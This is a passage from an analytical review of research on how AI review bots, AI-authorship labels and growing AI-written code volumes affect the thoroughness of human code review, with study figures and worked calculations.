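The comment about missing values helped reviewers a lot because it reminded them of something they would not have checked. The comment about the edge case made no clear difference, presumably because reviewers were already looking for edge cases.

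Spadini and colleagues found that showing developers a comment did not significantly reduce their detection of the different bug, and saw no reason to hide comments from later reviewers. Across both changes, 63 per cent of developers shown a comment found the different bug, compared with 71 per cent of those not shown one. That gap could easily be due to chance, but with so few participants it could also reflect a moderate loss in detection.

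The number of comments may explain why the two experiments had different results. A single comment gives an example of what can go wrong and is clearly not a full list. ChatGPT's nine comments look like the result of a complete check, so a reviewer has more reason to think that the other lines are correct. The students in Pittsburgh may have made the same assumption about text that Word had not underlined. Spadini and colleagues also told developers to find as many bugs as possible and to ignore style, which probably kept them searching.

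### Review bots at two companies

Beko, a maker of home appliances, added a GPT-4 review bot to its software projects in 2023 and 2024. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) examines 4,335 pull requests from three of those projects, including 1,568 that came after the bot was added. Developers marked 73.8 per cent of the bot's comments as resolved, the label for suggestions they had adopted. Some may have chosen it just to clear the comment, since Beko required them to deal with every comment before closing a pull request.

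If reviewers leave a bot to find problems, they can be expected to write fewer comments themselves. Across the three projects, the average fell only slightly, from 0.31 human comments per pull request to 0.28, but the projects differed widely.

| | Human comments per pull request, before and after | Average time to close, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 0.14, then 0.29 | 2 h 48 min, then 4 h 38 min |
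| Project 2 | 0.37, then 0.08 | 6 h 6 min, then 3 h 7 min |
| Project 3 | 0.50, then 0.49 | 20 h 22 min, then 30 h 51 min |

People seem to have left the reviewing to the bot only in the second project. In the first, human comments doubled. Because the study compares before and after, anything else that changed in a project could have contributed, including the summer holidays, when much of the later data was collected. Human reviewers at Beko also wrote few comments to begin with, about one for every three pull requests, while the bot averaged 3.65 on each.

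In a survey of 22 people on these projects, one respondent worried that reviewers would ignore problems because they would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it." That would be an omission error, but this is one person's prediction about colleagues, and most respondents thought the bot had slightly improved the code.

At Atlassian, a software company, people did write fewer comments. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared about 43,600 pull requests that had comments from the company's bot with about 43,000 that had none. Those with bot comments averaged 2.87 human comments instead of 4.45, and their median time to completion was 31 per cent shorter. The two groups may have differed in other ways, because the bot's filters helped decide which pull requests received comments. But human comments also fell across the company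 after the bot's general release, so such differences are less likely to explain the whole result.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues treat the drop in human comments as a lighter workload. The drop would be harmless if the bot had already made the same points, but in a separate test on past reviews, it made a point similar to a human reviewer's, in roughly the same place, in only 7 per cent of pull requests. It therefore seems unlikely that the bot replaced a third of human comments with equivalent ones. Perhaps developers who fixed what the bot found also fixed other problems, or reviewers stopped raising minor points. Reviewers may also have searched less. Neither company's study counted the bugs that got past review, so we don't know whether the missing comments would have mattered.

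### Before or after the reviewer's own reading

Tufano and colleagues advise companies to consider showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has submitted her own. The AI could then add to her findings without influencing how she read the code. Based on the figures from their experiment, a reviewer who found 50 per cent of the issues alone and then received ChatGPT's review would have between 50 per cent (if it raised only issues she had already found) and about 71 per cent (if its findings were independent of hers). Tufano and colleagues accept that she would save no time.

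Nobody seems to have tested this order on code by counting the bugs reviewers find. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest attempt, a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Ten people, mostly software engineers, each reviewed two real pull requests. For one, an AI assistant began with a summary of the change and a list of possible problems. For the other, it responded only when the reviewer asked it something. The researchers chose the second arrangement partly because of Tufano's results, hoping reviewers would examine all of the code if the AI had not marked any lines.

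Most participants preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large pull requests or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask the AI when they knew the code well or wanted more control. One feared becoming "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. Another thought an AI review would help most with colleagues who usually skim a change and approve it. This is reasonable, because those colleagues would not have searched the rest of the code anyway, so even a mediocre list of problems is an improvement.

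The trial cannot show whether it is better to see the AI's comments before or after reading the code. It recorded opinions and the researchers' observations but did not measure how many bugs people found. Reviewers who get help on request can also ask for it before reading any of the code.

*First Impressions* (2026) reports a direct test of the effect of order outside programming, using product reviews. An AI summary influenced people's ratings more when they saw it before other customers' reviews than after them. The customers' reviews had about the same influence in either position. This supports the idea that an AI's view carries extra weight when it comes first. But code review differs from rating products because a reviewer can check facts, such as whether hexadecimal uses base 16, while an opinion of a product has no correct answer.

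Showing the AI's comments later could also have drawbacks. A reviewer who knows they are coming may read less carefully, as she might if a second colleague were due to look. She may also rush through the comments because she has already made up her mind about the change. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 developers were more likely to find a bug if its file came early in the review, so whatever comes last may well get less attention. And a reviewer who faces a huge change in unfamiliar code may need help to get started.

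One WirelessCar participant suggested a compromise in which the AI first explains what the code does, and the reviewer then looks for problems before asking the AI whether there are more. This separates explaining the code from finding problems, which bots tend to do together. An explanation can still mislead, such as by calling the faulty conversion "hexadecimal", but it doesn't divide the code into lines with problems and lines without.

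Companies could also show the comments to the author first. At Beko, authors sometimes changed their code after the bot commented but before any colleague did. If the platform then hid the bot's comments from the reviewer, the author would get early corrections and the reviewer would still get a fresh look. The risk is that the author, following the bot's comments, fixes the clumsy parts that might have made a reviewer suspicious but leaves the base-8 bug in code that now looks tidy.

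*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a system that shows reviewers a full AI analysis beside the code as soon as they begin. The analysis includes an estimate of how likely the change is to contain bugs.

A proper test would give three groups of reviewers the same code. One group would see the AI's comments first, one would see them after submitting its own, and one would not see them at all. The test would compare the share of errors each group found among those the AI missed, because reviewers who see the comments can copy the rest. Reliably detecting a fall from 50 to 35 per cent would take about 170 chances per group to find an error the AI missed, and more if some reviewers are much better than others. Tufano's 24 reviews with ChatGPT's comments offered roughly 55 such chances, so the experiment would have to be bigger than Tufano's.

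## Code labelled as AI-written: more time, the same way of reading

An AI's comments draw a reviewer toward particular lines. An origin label, which marks code as AI-written, may also change how she reads. Eye tracking suggests that reviewers look at code for longer when they believe an AI wrote it, contrary to the simple worry that the label would make them relax. It is less clear that they find more mistakes.

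### The same lines, with and without a label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah and colleagues asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files. Most of the participants were software developers, and the group averaged seven years in the industry. Each file was about 77 lines long and looked like a pull request. The code came from pre-October 2021 versions of two popular open-source projects, so people had written all of it.

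The researchers told participants to imagine a company that lets its staff use a chatbot called CodeForgeAI, as long as they label the code it writes. CodeForgeAI does not exist. In two of the four files, one or two passages were labelled with a highlighted header giving the tool's name, a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The researchers rotated the labels, so some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one. Any difference in gaze therefore came from the label, not the code.

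The eye tracker recorded the total fixation time on each passage and the length of the saccades, or eye jumps, within it. Shorter saccades suggest closer reading.

| | Effect of the label (log scale) | 95% interval | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fixation time | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.56 | about 39% longer (9 to 75%) |
| Saccade length | 0.01 | −0.07 to 0.10 | about 1% longer (7% shorter to 11% longer) |

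The label showed no effect on saccade length. Saccades averaged roughly 85 to 110 pixels, so the interval allows a change of about ten pixels at most, which is less than half a typical word. If the label had turned scanning into line-by-line reading, the eye tracker would probably have detected it.

The label added more time to passages that took longer to review. It added little to code that people could review in a few seconds. It added around five seconds to a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds without the label, and about 15 seconds, or 60 per cent, to a complex 25-line passage.

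One participant, a game developer, said they would assume that strangely complicated code from a human had a purpose, because the author had gone to the effort of writing it. In AI code, the same complexity just looked odd to them. An AI label might therefore make reviewers more suspicious of complex code, because they no longer give it the benefit of the doubt they would give a colleague.

### What the extra seconds were for

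Khojah and colleagues' conclusion that the extra time did not make the reviews more thorough goes further than their data. If the eye's jumps stay the same length while total time on the same lines grows, the reader is either pausing longer at each spot or rereading the lines. Suppose a reviewer reads the shop's date filter once to see what it does, then again with an order dated 31 March in mind. She finds the mistake on the second reading, but her eyes could jump equally far both times. The many participants who said they had reviewed the labelled code more carefully may therefore have been right.

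The study did not record which bugs participants found, so it cannot show whether the extra time helped them find more. The researchers had planted faults, such as a wrong variable or function call, in labelled and unlabelled passages of all four files, but only to make the task realistic. They told participants that their performance would not be assessed. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues in which longer fixation on buggy code was associated with finding more bugs. The extra time may therefore have helped, but people may also look longer at a bug because they have already noticed it.

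The label also included a prompt, which 14 of the 32 participants said they had used in their review. Five treated it as a requirement and kept looking back and forth to check that the code did what the prompt asked. Seven treated it as documentation and read it first to learn what the code was for, and two did both. In one labelled function, the prompt asked for a conversion from Celsius to Kelvin, but the description inside the function mentioned Fahrenheit. A reader who compared the two had a good chance of noticing the mismatch.

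Only the labelled passages came with a prompt, so some of the extra time may have come from comparing the code with the prompt rather than from suspicion of AI. An "AI-generated" tag without a prompt might have a smaller effect than the table shows.

Participants' accounts of their own behaviour were also unreliable. Twenty said they had reviewed all the code in the same way, but they too tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention. A test manager who trusted AI code more than human code reported paying AI code little attention unless there was time to spare, but spent longer on the two files with labels than on the two without.

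The other 12 said they looked for different things in the labelled code. Those who trusted AI expected the logic to be sound and checked style and consistency, while those who distrusted it checked the logic. If reviewers generally behave this way, a label will help least the people most likely to miss a logic error. The label does not tell reviewers what to check, and participants described company policies that required care with AI code without saying what that involves.

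### Earlier experiments with labels

Two older experiments, from different periods of the technology, are useful mainly for showing how people responded to the label. Neither shows how well people check the output of current tools.

Before AI coding assistants were in general use, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, tracked the eyes of people judging small fixes to programs. Automatic repair tools had produced all the fixes, but the researchers attributed some to humans. When people believed a machine had made a fix, they shifted their gaze from the code to the tests. Saccades were about the same length under both labels, as in the later experiment.

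Looking at the tests can be a good strategy, since a test with the right case exposes a bug faster than reading does, but it can also be a way to avoid reading the code. Khojah and colleagues gave their participants no tests, so any extra attention had to go to the code or the prompt. At work, where most pull requests come with test results, reviewers who see a label might give some of that extra attention to the results instead.

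*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people dealt with errors. The researchers gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java projects containing code that Copilot had written in response to prompts chosen because they led it to make mistakes. In a zoo program, for example, the code for creating a lion included an instruction to set the colour of its feathers. Participants had 20 minutes per project to check and repair the code, and could use Copilot to help. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that Copilot had written the code.

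Participants who knew the code was AI-written were better at finding and repairing the errors. They also searched the code more and reported a higher mental workload. The others often failed to recognise that the code came from an AI, despite mistakes like the lion's feathers.

This is the most direct evidence that knowing the code's origin helps, but the informed participants also used Copilot more often during the repairs, so some of their advantage may have come from the tool instead of closer reading. With 14 people in each group, a few strong programmers could also have affected the result. All the projects contained errors, so extra suspicion was bound to help. In a project where the AI's code was nearly always right, the same suspicion would mostly waste effort.

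### Two working patches and a false author

A label can also change what people decide. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, using four real vulnerabilities in open-source Java programs, including one that let a crafted zip archive write files outside the intended folder. For each vulnerability, participants compared two patches, rated them and chose the better one. The researchers then told them that a human had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them choose again.

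In fact, the language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote all the patches. Every patch passed the tests for its vulnerability, and the researchers checked by hand that it worked. Each participant was told twice that the chosen patch was human-written and twice that it was AI-written. The analysis covers 79 master's students and 14 professionals.

| Switched to the other patch | After hearing that a human wrote their choice | After hearing that an AI wrote their choice |
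|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 30 of 158 (19.0%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| Everyone | 12 of 186 (6.5%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

The label made students about three times as likely to abandon a patch they had just judged the better of the two, even though they had learned nothing new about the code. This is close to the reverse of automation bias, since the students gave the machine's work less weight than they had thought it deserved when they examined it.

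The effect was still modest. People kept the supposedly AI-written patch 83 per cent of the time, and in more than 70 per cent of their explanations they did not comment on who had written the code. The result for professionals may mean that experience protects against this bias, but 14 people are too few to tell. Even if professionals were as likely to switch as the students, there would be about a 1 in 13 chance of seeing two or fewer switches in 28 choices.

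*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, the experiment in which 385 people accepted or rejected corrections, found no supported effect of the label. The tasks may explain the difference. Those people had to decide whether a correction was right, whereas Iannone's participants chose between two patches that both worked. A label can easily sway a close choice, but it may matter much less when the code itself contains a reason to reject it.

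Iannone and colleagues also found evidence of skimming that was unrelated to labels. They asked participants eight simple factual questions about the patches, such as the name of a new method, and excluded anyone who got five or more wrong. This removed 26 of the 119 people who had agreed to the use of their data. All 26 were apparently students, who could earn bonus points for taking part. The results therefore describe people who had read the patches with at least some care.

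Among those who remained, 86 per cent said readability had influenced their choices, and 82 per cent said comments had. Professionals mentioned security in only 27 per cent of their explanations, compared with 49 per cent for students. The researchers suggest that professionals took the security of the patches for granted because they knew the tests had passed. That assumption was correct in this experiment, but if a flawed patch had passed weak tests, the same habit would lead them to focus on tidiness rather than the flaw.

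### What reviewers report about AI pull requests

Reviewers describe much more suspicion when asked directly than these experiments show. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-authored pull requests. Each answered matching questions about human and AI authors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers. Both papers appeared in October 2026 and describe identical samples, so they apparently report the same survey and do not confirm each other.

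| Share of respondents | Human-authored change | AI-authored change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change if they cannot verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Likely to accept tidied-up code without further explanation if automated checks pass | 52.3% | 19.7% |

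Overall, 64.9 per cent trusted AI-authored changes less than human ones, 24.3 per cent trusted both equally and 10.9 per cent trusted the AI's more. Experience in reviewing code made no clear difference.

Among the eight kinds of change, the gap is largest for those that are supposed to leave the program's behaviour as it was, shown in the last row of the table. The share willing to accept documentation without explanation fell from 85.4 per cent when a human wrote it to 66.9 per cent when AI did. For security-sensitive code, the share fell only from 8.4 to 5.4 per cent, because hardly anyone would accept such code unexplained even from a human. Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper limits because the question about AI code always came after the one about human code and was worded slightly differently.

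The survey recorded what reviewers say they do, and the eye-tracking experiment showed how unreliable such reports can be. People answering paired questions can also see that the researchers are interested in a difference, and may describe the reviewer they would like to be. If reviewers did behave as they describe, they would be giving code the kind of review that the programmer's faulty date filter needs.

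The survey and the experiments are compatible because they compare different things. Khojah and Iannone changed only the label and kept the code the same. The survey respondents were thinking of real pull requests, which differ in many other ways. Of the 158 who explained why AI-authored changes are harder to approve, 41 per cent said that the code missed the context of the project, and 27 per cent complained of its size. About 30 per cent said it was hard to tell what the change was meant to do or whether the submitter understood it, and a similar share mentioned code that looks right but isn't. Someone could distrust the code for all these reasons without being prejudiced against the label.

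### Suspicious of a colleague's AI, relaxed about one's own

Programmers who accept an inline completion know that it came from an AI. Al Madi's students knew this too, yet they looked at each token for less time with Copilot than with a partner. Developers spend only 0.9 seconds on the suggestions they look at, so knowing the origin is presumably not enough to make people read closely. The extra time spent on labelled code must therefore depend partly on the situation.

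Khojah's participants were reviewing code to find faults. They had up to ten minutes for each file and nothing else to do, and each saw only two to four labelled passages. A programmer using autocomplete wants to finish the function she is writing, and every pause delays her. She also sees completions all day, so a label on every one would probably stop working as a warning.

The programmer at the online shop also thinks she has less reason to be suspicious. Reviewers distrust AI code partly because they cannot tell what it is for and have no author to ask. She knows what the line is for, because she wrote the comment above it. The suggestion seems to fit her plan, so she reads it as her own idea. The same person could therefore be wary of a colleague's AI code but accept a faulty completion in her own. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments followed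 the same people both reviewing and writing code.

Once a programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion, it soon becomes hard to tell where the code came from. In *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), a paper on a tool for AI-assisted programming, one programmer found it annoying when new AI code got mixed with their own unsaved work, because the two were hard to separate later. Another wanted to see which sections were handwritten and which prompts had produced the rest. Tang's uninformed participants often could not recognise AI code either.

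A colleague who reviews the date filter therefore sees it under the programmer's name. In Rahman's survey, 52.6 per cent of respondents said that one way they check difficult logic in human-written changes is to trust the author's reasoning. Only 15.0 per cent said they would trust an AI's output if the tests passed. But the programmer only glanced at the `<` in the date filter, so the reviewer is trusting reasoning that the programmer never did.

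### Labels as a remedy

An origin label could interrupt this, because the reviewer would know that the author may not have thought about the line. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends showing the label where the review takes place, because reviewers cannot reliably recognise AI code by its appearance. Its main evidence is Tang's experiment. It also stresses that the label verifies nothing; at best, the label prompts someone to check the code.

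A label can affect review only if it reaches the reviewer. If it exists only in the programmer's editor and is lost when she submits the change, the project's record will look complete when it isn't. The book *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends labelling the smallest unit of code whose label will survive the project's normal workflow. A label on a whole pull request survives easily but doesn't identify particular lines. A label on each line is more useful but less likely to survive, because people edit, move and merge lines.

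Labels also depend on contributors being honest about their use of AI. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, looked for AI policies in 1,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub. They found policies in 118 projects, and about 60 of those (51 per cent) required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

If only some passages in a file carry a label, a reviewer may assume that a person wrote and checked the rest, and read it less closely. Reviewers may also read less closely the lines that an AI review leaves without comments. Khojah and colleagues measured gaze only within the passages they had chosen, so participants who spent extra seconds on labelled code may have spent less time on other code. In a project where agents write nearly everything, nearly every line would have a label, so labels would no longer help reviewers decide where to look.

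Including the prompt seems more promising than using the label alone. It takes the author almost no effort and shows the reviewer what the code was supposed to do. If the date filter had come with the request "orders placed from start to end, both days included", the reviewer could have compared the `<` with those words. Khojah and colleagues suggest keeping prompts outside the code and letting reviewers choose whether to open them. That would spare people like one participant in *Choose Your Own Adventure*, who did not care where code came from if it worked and looked good, from reading prompts they don't want. However, the reviewers least inclined to check the code would also leave the prompts unread.

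## Review at work: more code for each reviewer

In the labelling experiments, reviewers had several minutes for each file and nothing else to do. Reviewers at work have a queue, and AI has made it longer in many companies. Several field studies and surveys describe how review changes when the queue grows, but they rarely count the errors that people miss.

### A company that set out to double its output

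In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (code changes adopted by the project) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

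The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. More developers were also active by then, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

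Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a human-written review comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share covered by AI review tools rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

People did more reviewing, although these percentages seem to show less. The counts in the table are approximate because they come from applying the percentages to the growth in volume.

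| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a human without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. We can't tell how many of these approvals were a formality.

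Reviewers did not neglect AI-authored code more than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, the AI-authored ones received about 9 per cent more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review. They also took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review, but did not go through more rounds of revision.

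This is compatible with the fall in human review across the company. Reviewers seem to have cut back on all pull requests, and a comparison within one month cannot detect a decline that affects every pull request in that month. By the end, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the AI label. However, the labels were not random, and if developers used AI for the more complicated work, those changes would have attracted extra comments anyway.

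Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Overall waiting times fell, mainly because fewer pull requests had to wait for a person. Pull requests that a person still reviewed with comments moved no faster than before. In 2026, the slowest tenth of these took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge, compared with about 63 before the surge.

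The company's records show no collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly, though it can fall simply because there are more pull requests. The number of these reversals per developer rose about 1.4 times, while pull requests rose 1.8 times. Bug fixes rose 2.6 times, but He and colleagues could not tell whether they repaired old bugs or new ones. Developers did not open unusually many bug fixes in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, but a mistake like the missing day in the shop's monthly total could easily take longer to notice.

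### Who goes unreviewed

One company's reviewers may not be typical. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) collected figures from the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI, as background to their proposal in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* to audit whether developers understand their own work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written pull requests, with three quarters ending in June 2026.

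People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when each contributor, rather than each pull request, counted equally.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one developer submits 90 AI-written changes and colleagues review 60 per cent of them, while nine other developers submit ten each and get 80 per cent reviewed. The review rate is 70 per cent across all 180 changes, but 78 per cent when averaged over the ten developers. The first figure is lower because half the changes come from the one developer whose code is reviewed less often, while the typical developer still gets 80 per cent reviewed.

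The most prolific accounts get much less review. Bodkin and colleagues set apart 42 accounts that each had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter, or more than three a day including weekends. People reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of these accounts' pull requests. In the projects active throughout, the quarterly median was 40 per cent, so part of the low figure reflects a change in which projects are in the data. The rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024. The researchers defined this group by volume, whether or not there was evidence of AI, so its low review rate does not measure how people treat AI code. Bulk submissions may include many routine changes that a project has decided not to review one by one.

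Human comments per thousand lines of code fell much further. By June 2026, the rate was 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI and 46 per cent for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues regard this as a sign of reduced attention, but it is a weak one because the amount of code submitted by regular contributors had risen by a median of 183 per cent. If reviewers put in the same effort and wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would still fall to 35 per cent of its earlier level.

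Comments are also a poor record of reading. A reviewer may study 400 lines, find nothing wrong and leave no comment, or glance at the first function and leave a comment about a variable name. Bots may have raised some points before the reviewer did. A long file of test data also needs less discussion than ten lines of date arithmetic. Many developers use AI without leaving a trace, so part of the fall for "non-AI" code may come from unidentified AI code. Bodkin and colleagues warn that a change in such measures does not prove that understanding has declined.

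### Do reviewers relax with experience?

Following the same reviewers over time avoids some of these problems. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in open-source projects during 2025. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period.

Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from opening a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

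Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is that reviewers become habituated as their workload grows, and after many harmless changes stop inspecting each one closely. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who finds less wrong with a change has more reason to approve it and less to comment on.

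The agents' code may well have improved, since all the agents received updates that year, and the researchers had no measure of its quality. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June. This makes it unlikely that reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, but one would also expect it if the agents were improving and the humans were not. The longer wait suggests a growing queue, although reviewers may have left the agents' pull requests until last.

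### Bigger changes, and authors who can't explain them

Meta has the same shortage of reviewers on a larger scale. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that the amount of code in the average human-submitted change grew by 105.9 per cent in a year, while the number of changes per developer grew by 51 per cent. Multiplying the two suggests that each developer now produces roughly three times as much code. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have had thousands of changes waiting for review.

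Meta responded with a system that automatically reviews and adopts some changes. A model first estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident, and only those with low scores qualify. An AI reviewer must then determine with confidence that everything in the change belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code. Changes that went through the system were later reversed a third as often as other changes and had one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

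Meta picked the safest changes for the AI to review, so these figures do not show that it reviews better than people do. In Adams and colleagues' example, the risk model flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then over 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, so the two groups' incident rates would differ greatly even without review. A fair test would give people and the AI similar low-risk changes to review.

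A large change is harder to review if its author can't explain it. Before running their survey in July and August 2026, Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. One interviewee said that authors no longer look at the code they produce and, when asked about a choice, answer, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Another complained of having to coach an author's AI through the author, who passed comments back and forth without taking responsibility for the result.

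The survey shows how common such problems are. The last two columns leave out people who saw no change.

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
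| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The author's revisions did not address the reviewer's comments | 14% | 24% | 31% |

The survey supports the complaint that authors can't explain their code, but not everything the interviewees said. Respondents said that authors repeated mistakes and ignored comments less often than before AI. They reported no clear change in how often they found problems the author should have caught. An author who hasn't read the code may still submit few obvious errors, because the AI makes few or has already corrected them.

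The people interviewed may have had a worse experience than most, because they reviewed far more than the average developer and some worked with a lot of old code, which AI handles less well. The survey has its own bias, since only 9 per cent of those invited gave usable answers, and developers fed up with review may have been keener to reply.

One interviewee described the kind of bug that worries reviewers. An AI fixed a problem in an email program but broke part of the way people nearly always view their mail. The team realised this only after adopting the change. A reviewer who checked only whether the reported problem was gone would have approved it.

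### How many developers read every line?

A reviewer is the second person to check AI-generated code only if the developer who submitted it has read it thoroughly. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) asked 116 developers and others who work with code in Bangladesh how they read AI-generated code before running it. A quarter said they read every line thoroughly, 44.8 per cent said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2 per cent said they skimmed it or ran it immediately.

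The share of thorough readers can be much higher. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 75 per cent of the developers said they read every line of the AI's code. They had high standards for their code and accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's attempts. The tools they used also wrote less than current agents do. In a newer survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code.

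In Latif and colleagues' survey, respondents who read more carefully reported accepting fewer AI suggestions that later turned out to have bugs. The correlation was −0.53, which is strong for a survey of this kind. This fits the idea that careful reading catches bugs but doesn't prove it.

The same person reported both how much of the code they read and how many bugs they let through, and nobody checked either answer against the code. Someone who likes to appear careful will report reading everything and letting few bugs through. Developers who really are careful may also plan requests better, split work into smaller tasks and run more tests, any of which could prevent bugs. A developer who accepts ten times as much AI code also has more chances to accept a bug and less time to read each line.

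Experience might also explain why careful reading and fewer bugs went together, but it can't be the only reason. About half of the respondents with eight or more years of programming experience read every line, compared with roughly one in ten of the others. Across all respondents, though, years of experience correlated with careful reading at only 0.27. If experience were the only reason for the link, then in a simple linear model the correlation between careful reading and fewer bugs would be the product of experience's correlations with each, so it could be no stronger than 0.27.

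The survey could also understate the benefit of reading, because people can report only the bugs they know about. All but one of the respondents had accepted AI code that later proved to have a bug, but developers who skim may never learn of some of their bugs, especially if a colleague fixes them without telling them. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to assign people at random to read or skim the same faulty code.

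### Three times as many changes, half as many faults

A simple calculation can separate the effect of more code from the effect of weaker review. Suppose a team submits 100 changes a month, 10 per cent of them contain a bug, and review catches 60 per cent of the bugs. The number that get through is

b = n × q × (1 − k)

where n is the number of changes, q is the share with a bug and k is the share of bugs caught. Here that is 100 × 0.1 × 0.4, or four. Now suppose the team adopts an AI that halves the share of faulty changes but triples their number.

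| | Changes | With a bug | Caught | Bugs that get through | Per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10% | 60% | 4 | 4 |
| With AI, same catch rate | 300 | 5% | 60% | 6 | 2 |
| With AI, lower catch rate | 300 | 5% | 40% | 9 | 3 |

Two of the five extra bugs in the last row would have appeared even if review had remained as effective as before. To keep the total at four, reviewers would have to catch 73 per cent of the bugs while reviewing three times as many changes.

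The catch rate can also fall without anyone reading less carefully. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. If reviewers find 60 per cent of the bugs in the changes they look at, that drop would lower the overall catch rate from 53 to 41 per cent. The real fall would be smaller if people skipped the safest changes or if AI reviewers caught some of the bugs.

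The team also can't count on only 5 per cent of submitted changes having a bug. Suppose the AI puts a bug in 10 per cent of changes, and authors normally find half of those bugs before submitting. If they stop reading their own code, 10 per cent of submitted changes will have a bug, and 12 bugs will get through review at the original catch rate or 18 at the lower one.

Whether a team should care more about bugs per change or total bugs depends on what the extra changes are worth. Nine bugs a month may be acceptable if users get three times as many useful features, but there is little evidence that they do. Jellyfish, which supplies data on software teams, has summarised a preliminary version of a study of 100,000 engineers at 500 companies by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. Coding became faster and quality did not seem to suffer, but the number of features shipped did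 not increase significantly. Jellyfish suggests that some of the saved time may have gone into testing, more thorough reviews or cleaning up old code, any of which could reduce bugs without adding features.

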